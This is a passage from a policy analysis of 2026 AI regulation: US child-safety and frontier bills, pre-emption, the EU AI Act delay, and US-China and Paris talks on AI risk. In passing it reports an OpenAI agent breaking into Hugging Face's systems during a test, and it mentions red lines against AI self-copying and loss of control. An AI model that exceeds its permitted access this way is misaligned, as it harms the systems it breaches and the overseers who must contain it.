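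The House moved faster on child safety than on AI. On 29 June 2026 it passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The bill deals mostly with online platforms but also requires parental controls for AI chatbots. Democrats had secured a change that lets states keep stricter laws, so that the federal rules would be "a floor, not the ceiling", as Representative Frank Pallone put it. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

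The House vote left much unsettled. Several senators wanted a stronger "duty of care", which would oblige platforms to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. A Senate committee later approved four child-safety proposals, some of them on chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with the House package, which some senators had called "toothless". Bills on chatbots also competed with one another. In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff had introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a separate bipartisan framework described in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Near-universal agreement that children need protection had not produced agreement on a law, which is a reason to be cautious about how far that agreement would extend to frontier models.

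### Pre-emption and the carve-out for children

Supporters of pre-emption learned from the failed moratorium to exempt child-safety laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety. Such an exception, called a carve-out, could split the alliance that had defeated the moratorium, because children's groups would keep the laws they cared about most.

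When the White House published its legislative recommendations in March 2026, Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026) rejected the idea that the federal government should stop states from passing AI safety laws. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* reported that House Republican leaders endorsed the recommendations and that Cruz was expected to lead on a bill.

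In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a frontier model with unprecedented skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that this had persuaded her to work with the Republican Jay Obernolte, who had long wanted a single national standard. On 4 June they published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

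The draft exempted laws on how people use AI, but Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that this might not have protected state rules on chatbots. If a state ordered a company to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm, and the company could comply only by retraining the model, a court could decide that the state was in effect regulating development. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning when it stopped California from controlling slaughterhouses through a ban on meat sales. Bullock thought the draft might override many state laws on chatbots and children, and would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce CSAM.

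Groups concerned with severe AI risks criticized the draft over child safety, even though it was mainly about frontier AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk but complained that states had done far more on child safety. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, also objected that the draft traded away laws protecting children, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock thought the trade was bad politics because it would take something from a powerful group of voters and offer them nothing on child safety in return. He also expected many child-safety advocates to drop their opposition if the bill clearly overrode only state laws on frontier AI.

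Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Trahan, Obernolte and their colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

- Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on the model's abilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
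- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge continuously whether it was controlling catastrophic risks.

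The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. A developer that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day. Few child-safety laws on AI have included commitments as costly as these would be.

The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but it expressly preserves laws protecting minors. Objections about children had been prominent in the dispute over the June draft, and the July bill removed their main cause, so child safety had some effect on the text. Nobody has shown that these objections were decisive, since frontier safety groups had also demanded narrower pre-emption.

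The FRONTIER Act would separate child safety from catastrophic risk almost completely. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, unsupervised crimes or loss of control. Sixty suicides to which a chatbot contributed would not qualify, because they would be separate incidents. Verifiers would have no duty to look for harm to teenagers. States could still regulate chatbots for minors but could not strengthen their frontier laws. A children's charity would have little reason to defend California's frontier law, SB 53, if the child-safety laws it supports were not under threat.

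A state might still be able to address severe AI risks through a child-safety law that requires general-purpose models to pass safety tests before minors use them. A court would have to decide whether the tests were really about children, and the more they resembled a frontier audit, the more likely a judge would be to strike them down.

Still, separating child safety from frontier AI rules may have helped the frontier rules by removing a reason to oppose them. A carve-out can therefore be useful to people worried about severe AI risks, even though it prevents agreement on child safety from carrying over to those risks. The disadvantage comes later, if Congress passes a weak law and states can no longer improve on it.

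Events in frontier AI also continued to drive the debate about it, and policymakers took two steps that did not depend on a chatbot law. On 12 June the administration used export controls to keep foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked in August for new language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

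Staff have moved between frontier AI policy and child safety, although the best-known example, Bruce Reed, went from frontier policy to child safety. Reed led work on President Joe Biden's AI executive order and obtained voluntary promises from frontier developers. He now heads Common Sense Media's youth AI safety institute, according to Tech Policy Press. He could help bring methods from child safety back to frontier policy, but he had his contacts among frontier developers before he took the job.

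### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Any bill the present Congress has not passed by then will lapse. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes there, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Hashim expected a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, though President Trump would have to sign it.

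It is not obvious that child safety caused this opening. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the poll question combined the two, and Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. Campaign money also mattered. Gage counts $44.4 million from groups that want stricter AI rules and $27.9 million from their opponents.

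Democrats disagree about where to begin regulating AI. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes one group that would start with easy measures, such as making state disclosure rules national or limiting addictive features aimed at children, and another that wants independent audits of frontier models. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that the party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver.

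Leicht's warning could still come true in Congress. States had room for separate laws on child safety and audits, but Congress passes few laws, and a president might sign a popular bill on children and veto one on audits. Democrats could avoid that by putting both in a single bill, so that a vote against audits would also be a vote against protecting children. The European Commission tried a similar political link in 1965, when it tied farm money to its own powers, and opponents would probably notice this one just as quickly.

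### Europe's ban and its delay

The European Union combined child protection and a loosening of AI regulation in the same law. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or marks exams, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements in a package called the Digital Omnibus, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

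Around the new year, users of the social network X got Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised pictures of real people, including minors. European legislators then amended the AI Act to ban "nudification" apps and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December, according to the National Law Review and the Commission's announcement. The amendment also postponed the Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for the other.

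The Commission had proposed the delay before the Grok scandal, so the ban did not cause it. Governments worried about the burden on companies wanted the delay anyway. The ban may still have made the package easier to support, since anyone voting against the delay in the final text would also have voted against the ban. To that extent, the package may fit Leicht's fear that a popular measure for children would cover a retreat elsewhere.

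The Omnibus kept the rules for the most capable general-purpose models in place, so it did not trade frontier safety for child safety. The Commission's powers to enforce those rules began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The postponed duties apply to high-risk systems, which are mostly ordinary software used for important decisions. Some of this software decides school admissions or watches pupils during exams, so some of the people who lost protection were children. The Omnibus, too, kept child safety separate from frontier rules, and it addressed one visible harm to children sooner than several less visible ones.

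### Experiments on small remedies and frightening stories

Experiments can show how people's opinions would differ if a narrow remedy did not exist, which we cannot learn from laws alone. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Some participants considered only a carbon tax, while others could also choose a "nudge" that would enrol households in green electricity unless they opted out. The nudge was cheaper and would achieve much less, but people who had it as an option were less likely to support the tax.

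The researchers attribute the drop in support for the tax to false hope that a painless remedy will make a costly one unnecessary. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax no longer fell, and participants still liked the nudge. Applied to AI, this finding would suggest that advocates of age checks should be open about how much the checks leave undone.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. A nudge and a carbon tax both address climate change, while an age check and a test of whether a model helps with pathogens address different dangers. Voters who see the dangers as different should not think that one law makes the other unnecessary. Voters who see a single problem, companies releasing AI without enough care, might be satisfied by whichever law comes first, even if it does less. But Weiss hopes to win over these same voters, because they are the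 most likely to move from worrying about chatbots to worrying about frontier models.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a different fear, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, publishing their plan before collecting the data. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried people more throughout.

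This makes it less likely that more public concern about one danger means less about another. However, Hoes and Gilardi studied how stories about severe AI risks affect concern about present harms, while carry-over from child safety would require concern about a present harm to increase concern about severe risks. Their participants also read only a few headlines, whereas the parents' lawsuits have been in the news for two years.

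Neither set of experiments tested whether reading about a teenager's death changes support for frontier rules, or whether that support falls once a child-safety law has passed. Neither measured how legislators divide their time, which Leicht treats as the scarcer resource. The effect of passing a law on public support would not be hard to test. Researchers could tell one group that Congress had just passed a strict law on chatbots and children, tell another that the bill had failed, and ask both whether they support compulsory tests for frontier models. They would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 55%.

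## How the United States and China came to discuss severe AI risks, 2023 to 2026

In the American debate, events in frontier AI often changed policy on frontier models without help from child-safety laws. The same may be true between countries. On this view, rivals start to cooperate when both become afraid of the same thing, as the American and Soviet governments did after the Cuban missile crisis, and they don't need to practise on an easier subject first.

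The United States and China are the best test of this explanation. They host most of the leading developers and neither signed the Paris Call, but they have discussed severe AI risks without any known earlier agreement on AI and children. If shared danger explains the talks, they should follow alarming events and deal with whatever caused the alarm. If work on child safety helped bring about the talks, they should involve some of the people, contacts or texts from that work.

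### A first attempt in Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after both countries signed the Bletchley declaration. Concern about AI had grown quickly since the launch of ChatGPT a year earlier, but there had been no AI crisis comparable to the Cuban missile crisis.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

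In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI policy, credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement. MacCarthy and Schonander think each government already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, so the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. If so, neither gave anything up. The statement may still have reassured both sides about a subject they normally keep secret, but neither could verify that the other was complying.

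Then the talks lapsed for two years. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025. That September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council, while China supported multilateral oversight, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recounts. AI models became much more capable during those two years, which increased the shared danger, but the danger alone was not enough to keep the talks going after a change of president.

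### Mythos and the Beijing summit

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and said it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for restarting the talks. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their defences, and the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

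Five weeks later Trump visited Beijing, where he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks were meant to keep powerful models from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda.

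This fits the shared-danger explanation much better than the Geneva talks do. An alarming event came first, and Bessent's aim matched it, because a model that finds weaknesses in software is most worrying when criminals can use it. In an essay published the day Trump's visit began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, also cited Mythos as a reason to manage AI risks.

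Mythos was probably not the only cause of the talks. The newsletter article records that two prominent Chinese figures had called for cooperation before anyone outside Anthropic had heard much about the model. The scholar Zhao Hai did so at Davos in January, and the former diplomat Fu Ying at Munich in February. Trump and Xi also had trade to discuss, so they would have met anyway. Mythos may have brought forward talks that some officials already wanted.

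An alarming model gives governments a reason to talk, but it can also drive rivals apart by giving them a reason to build a better one first. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most capable models in June, and in July it was still restricting Mythos 5 to approved American users. Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the problem as a paradox in which the harder each country looks for security in a technological lead, the less secure both may become.

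GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) names four risks that worry very different governments: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. Regulators' definitions are also converging. South Korea's law, a Chinese technical framework and the June draft bill in the US Congress all give special treatment to models trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations or more. But the article concedes that "shared anxiety is not a policy". Governments that fear the same risk can each test their own models for it without promising one another anything.

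### From trade talks to an incident channel

Bessent expected the dialogue to start within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but it took about eighteen. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue in the United States in September, as part of their eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

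This is a form of carry-over, but from trade rather than child safety. Officials who already met regularly to discuss tariffs added AI to their agenda, and Bessent led on both subjects. That is some evidence that contacts from low politics can help with high politics. But the arrangement also has the weakness Hoffmann described, since a quarrel over tariffs or computer chips could interrupt the talks on AI.

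Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what a report would contain. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

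Three weeks earlier, Xiao Qian, who helps to run a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had explained why such a channel could matter. Xiao (2026) warned in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack and retaliate before it had time to find out the cause.

An invented example shows how much a warning could help. Suppose an AI agent running on Chinese servers disrupts an American power company, and American officials think there is a 30% chance that China meant it to. Suppose also that China would call to say the disruption was an accident after 80% of real accidents and 20% of deliberate attacks. A call would then lower the officials' estimate to about 10%, and silence would raise it to about 63%. If China were equally likely to call in both cases, a call would leave the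 estimate at 30%.

The channel would therefore be useful only if each government had some reason to believe the other. A government that failed to use it would also look suspicious. Officials who had worked together on child safety might find it easier to believe one another. But a government gains little by lying about how a chatbot treats teenagers, so its honesty on that subject is weak evidence that it would tell the truth after a cyberattack.

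### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech nine days earlier in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This was the closest the official talks had come to pre-release testing. He did not suggest that either country would let the other examine its models.

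After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent went further, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first promise would seem to rule out a missile defence system that fires by itself, while the second would allow it.

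Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes a vaguer position. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions or a new round of the AI dialogue, which had been due in November. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

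Neither country has yet conceded much. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and both leaders had rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The two are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

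So far, the two governments have responded to shared danger by talking and promising warnings, but neither has delayed a model because of it. The United States may also value the talks as a source of information. Former US officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. A government can want that information without intending to restrain its own developers.

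### Whether children were on the agenda

Neither Bessent nor the Chinese government has announced child safety as an aim of the talks. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting lists several subjects on which the two countries already cooperate, including drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud, but not the protection of children. Chinese experts who proposed agendas around the May summit suggested nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, deepfakes, employment and public health. MacCarthy and Schonander's shorter list of initial topics does not include child safety either.

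The order of events also counts against child safety as a cause. The children's coalition launched two years after the Geneva talks and two months after Trump and Xi agreed on the new dialogue. Officials may have mentioned children in private, since both governments publish only short accounts of their meetings, which could have left this out. But if the subject had mattered much, the governments would have had good reason to say so, because it would have been the least controversial item on the agenda.

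The state visit in September was an obvious opportunity to discuss child safety. Melania Trump, the president's wife, had campaigned for the 2025 US law against sharing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. During the visit, she and Peng Liyuan, Xi's wife, went to a museum of Asian art, where Peng thanked the United States for returning Chinese relics, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. first ladies visit National Museum of Asian Art* (2026).

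The exception is Xiao, who observes that both countries increasingly worry about protecting children from AI. She groups this with jobs and education as perhaps the least politically sensitive area, where the governments could most easily "demonstrate goodwill". In the debate about the US–China talks, this comes closest to the claim that agreement on child safety can lead to cooperation on severe risks. But Xiao doesn't say how goodwill over children would help with biological weapons, and she doesn't propose starting with child safety.

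### Similar rules for chatbots

The two countries would have plenty to discuss, because their rules on chatbots and minors have become similar. China has limited children's time online for years. Since 2021, for example, it has allowed minors to play online games only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, for an hour a day. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional relationships with users. The table compares that draft with California's SB 243, because the United States has no national law on companion chatbots.

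| Subject | Chinese draft of December 2025 | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | All users get a reminder to take a break after two hours | Known minors get a reminder every three hours |
| Suicide | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company follows a protocol, which includes referring users to crisis services |
| Parents | A guardian must consent before a minor uses a chatbot for emotional companionship | The law does not require parental consent |
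| Unknown age | The company must try to recognise minors and switch them to a special mode | The special protections apply to users the company knows are minors |
| Enforcement | Regulators can order a company to suspend its service | People harmed by a violation can sue |

Both approaches treat emotional dependence and suicide as the main dangers, and both call for interrupting long conversations. The Chinese draft is stricter for companies and gives parents more control. It also tells companies to use training data that reflects "core socialist values", a political requirement that no American law could copy.

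There is no sign that these similarities have led to joint work. One reason is that the officials negotiating on AI are not the ones who make these rules. China's rules come from a national internet regulator and the American ones mostly from state legislatures, while the US Treasury and China's trade negotiators handle the AI talks. The United States also has no national chatbot law that Bessent could offer to coordinate with China's. Even cooperation against CSAM lacks a strong common basis, because China signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi and the United States did not.

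Similar laws also reduce the need for an agreement, since each government can protect its own teenagers alone. A joint project might still be worthwhile, such as a test of whether safeguards that work in English also work in Chinese. Researchers from both countries could do this without discussing weapons or trade secrets, and would learn how to run a test together. Within China, cooperation on child safety might carry over to severe AI risks more easily, because the Cyberspace Administration already supervises both generative AI in general and services for children.

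### Starting small and starting with terrorists

MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to address severe risks from the beginning while building confidence gradually. Technical officials would meet regularly to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. The two sides would not trade concessions. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the exchanges had restored "a minimum level of trust".

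MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment. If both countries learn that a certain test detects a dangerous ability, each can adopt it for its own benefit, whatever the other does. This approach would suit safeguards such as protecting a model from theft, but it would not solve the prisoner's dilemma over holding back profitable models. Solving that requires the kind of bargain they want to avoid.

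Others hoped for more from the start. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposed a crisis mechanism with red lines on cyberattacks, biological weapons and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander considered both proposals too ambitious for the next phase. Events have mostly supported their view, since by November the governments had agreed on an emergency channel but had published no red lines.

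Xiao would begin with misuse by non-state actors, particularly cyberattacks and biological weapons. The two governments could agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect, draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities, and make their systems for labelling AI-generated content compatible. They could then move on to malfunctions, with a joint working group on testing and incident reports.

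Neither government benefits if terrorists get a pathogen. Their interests overlap here, much as those of the two navies did when they agreed to stop endangering each other's ships. Bessent described a similar aim in May, which makes keeping pathogens from terrorists the most plausible subject for early progress.

However, an effective agreement to keep powerful models from non-state actors would burden China more than the United States. Nearly all of China's leading models are open-weight, so terrorists can obtain them too. China might have to give up its main way of spreading its technology, while American companies that sell access through their own servers would change much less. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure over open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. They suggest joint research on making these models safer, which would require less of China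 but leave the most difficult problem unsolved for now.

Xiao thinks the obstacles are more political than technical, and advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The United States ignored this advice in November, but the leaders still met. This suggests the talks can continue despite some hostility, although the governments might have agreed on something more definite without it.

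### What the unofficial dialogues contributed

Researchers kept meeting while the official talks were suspended. Brookings and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. By early 2026 it had held twelve rounds, paid for by private foundations. According to China Focus, its most tangible product is a glossary with American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, first published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. The glossary matters because two governments that define "loss of control" differently could sign the same text and later disagree about what it means.

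The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series, brought leading scientists together five times, starting in October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five red lines that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without permission and helping to develop weapons.

Like the Pugwash Conferences, these meetings combine independence with government interest, and in both cases the evidence that they changed policy is weak. The China Focus essay found no mechanism for getting the glossary's definitions into American technical standards. In Washington, the people who attend the dialogues mostly work in different circles from those who advise Congress on competition with China. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes it harder for Americans to know whether they are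 hearing a personal opinion.

The essay also said that an official framework for AI cooperation might not emerge under Trump, which the Beijing summit soon proved too pessimistic. Political leaders restarted the talks, but the dialogues had kept experts available to advise them. Xiao's proposals and those published by Brookings overlap on testing, weapons and cyber risks. They come from the two institutions that had been meeting since 2019. It is unclear whether officials have used the glossary or the proposals. The researchers built their contacts by discussing dangerous subjects, rather than starting with child safety or another easy topic.

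### The White House commitment and the United Nations

Developments in frontier AI itself prompted most of the other steps on frontier risk in 2026. In June Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release. GCSP notes that the order centres on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licences. It therefore looks more like a response to Mythos than to parents' lawsuits.

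In September the White House obtained a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking other systems, accept outside evaluation, and have an independent committee of the board review progress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump announced no means of enforcement and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the plan "a start".

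Duball traces the commitment to a series of security incidents and to developers' own calls to slow down. In the best-known incident, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Xiao adds that defenders contained the breach partly with an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, an unusually direct example of technology from one country helping with an accident in the other.

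None of the duties that Duball describes concerns children. The White House text does share signatories with the Safety by Design principles against CSAM, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI adopted in 2024. But a month later all four also made the Seoul pledge on severe risks, which is a much closer model for the White House text. Companies may also sign many voluntary promises simply because the promises require little of them.

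The UN Security Council debated frontier AI on 23 September, the day Xi's state visit to Washington began. The Hugging Face incident had already alarmed governments by then, but the Council often holds prominent debates in the week when national leaders are in New York for the General Assembly, so the date is weak evidence of what prompted this one. The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", also from 2026, is about severe risks too, judging by its title. To count either the debate or the call as carry-over from work on child safety, an advocate would have to identify a person, clause or method that came from that work.

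## The children's coalition and the Paris Call, June to November 2026

The American and Chinese governments began discussing AI without visible help from work on child safety. France offers a more direct test because its government pursued child safety and frontier risk together in 2026, with some of the same companies, and obtained a text on each within two days. If agreement about children helps governments cooperate on frontier models, some evidence of this should appear between June and November.

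### OpenAI's institute and the G7 summit

In June OpenAI called for an international institute for youth AI safety, shortly before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, were due to meet at Evian in France. The company argued that only a permanent body could follow up what a summit started. Under its proposal, governments could either found a new institute or give a national AI institute a worldwide mandate to share research and guidance, though OpenAI cared more about what the institute did than which option they chose.

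The choice would matter a good deal for severe AI risks. A new institute would probably hire psychologists, teachers and specialists in online abuse. If governments gave the job to Britain's AI Security Institute, those specialists would work beside people who test models for dangerous abilities, and could use the testers' computers and agreements with developers. But an institute for frontier risks would then be helping child safety, as the AI Security Institute already does.

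OpenAI also proposed nine principles for any G7 agreement. Among other things, companies would estimate users' ages, assess the risks to young people every year, give parents controls and stop selling minors' personal data. The ninth principle, which has the most potential beyond child safety, would have independent auditors follow common standards so that one country could accept an audit done in another. Governments would need something similar before they relied on foreign tests of frontier models. However, none of the principles would let a regulator hold back a product until it passed a test.

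Common standards would suit OpenAI's interests, much as a single market suited European industrialists. OpenAI's foundation also supported Common Sense Media's youth AI safety institute, which OpenAI said the international body could build on. Self-interest doesn't count against the idea, but an institute that takes developers' money needs strong rules to protect its findings, whether it studies child safety or severe AI risks.

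The G7's digital ministers had already agreed on their first common principles for protecting children online. According to Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online*, these cover harmful content, exploitation and AI chatbots, and the ministers linked them to broader commitments on "safe, trustworthy and open AI". That phrase is too vague to show that concern for children led the ministers towards action on severe risks. As a G7 member, the United States had accepted these principles months before it declined to sign the Paris Call.

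Many of the people who later worked on the children's coalition were in contact by then. Media India's *Paris Peace Forum to host meet on ‘AI for children’* (2026) announced an event in Paris on 15 June, organised by the Paris Peace Forum and everyone.ai, its partner in the earlier iRAISE alliance. OpenAI planned its own discussion there around the summit, with speakers including Clara Chappaz, the French ambassador for AI and digital affairs, and people from everyone.ai.

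OpenAI expected youth safety to be a key focus at Evian. The signatories of the Paris Call later named the "G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts that had prepared the way for cooperation on frontier models. Evian is therefore part of the background to both November texts. This is only a weak link between them, because leaders discuss many subjects at a summit, and the discussions of frontier models there did not depend on the work on child safety.

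In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, separately proposed a US-led forum on AI standards. A neofunctionalist might have expected the company to start with the youth institute and widen its mandate once it had proved useful. A separate forum is closer to what Schmitter called spill-around, in which a new subject gets a new body and the existing one stays the same. Altman may have judged that Washington would not accept standards for American developers from a body it did not lead.

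### The coalition and its action plan

The children's coalition began in Geneva on 7 July, during the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN News described its members as governments, UN agencies, technology companies, civil society groups, educators and child welfare experts. France listed 18 states in the coalition that month, and 26 states backed its action plan in September.

The plan's most ambitious and most distant aim is to require approval before release for AI services promoted as good for children. Much would depend on what "promoted" covers. If the rule covered only products that companies advertise for children, a developer could avoid it by advertising a general-purpose chatbot to adults, even if millions of teenagers used it. Inspectors would then see toys and homework tutors but not the frontier models that matter for severe risks. If the rule covered any model that many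 children use, inspectors would need access to the same systems that frontier evaluators study, and companies would resist the rule much more strongly.

Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that leaders from more than twenty countries also called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems in September, although France had not signed their appeal. While 26 states backed the children's plan and nine backed the Paris Call, the difference in support between child safety and action on severe AI risks may therefore be smaller than those totals suggest.

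### Two meetings in two days

Macron dealt with frontier models and children at separate meetings in November. The Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026) records a working session on AI safety with about fifty participants on Monday 9 November. Stanciuc lists Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president Brad Smith among those who joined by video. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also took part. A summit on childhood took place the next day at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation.

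The children's charter came a day after the Paris Call, so signing it cannot have helped anyone agree on frontier models. The coalition could have helped, because it was already four months old. The Paris Call could also have influenced the charter, since an executive who had just promised Macron to make frontier models safer would have found it awkward to refuse to sign his charter on children the next day.

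Macron's description of the charter was stronger than its text. On Monday he announced that AI companies would accept the principle of "pre-audit" and "pre-certification" before their models reached children. Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026) found that the word "certification" did not appear in the published charter, under which companies would do the testing themselves, "where relevant". An AI system writes all of the newspaper's articles, so its reporting deserves some caution, but the finding fits OpenAI's summary of the charter, which mentions principles and research but no outside approval.

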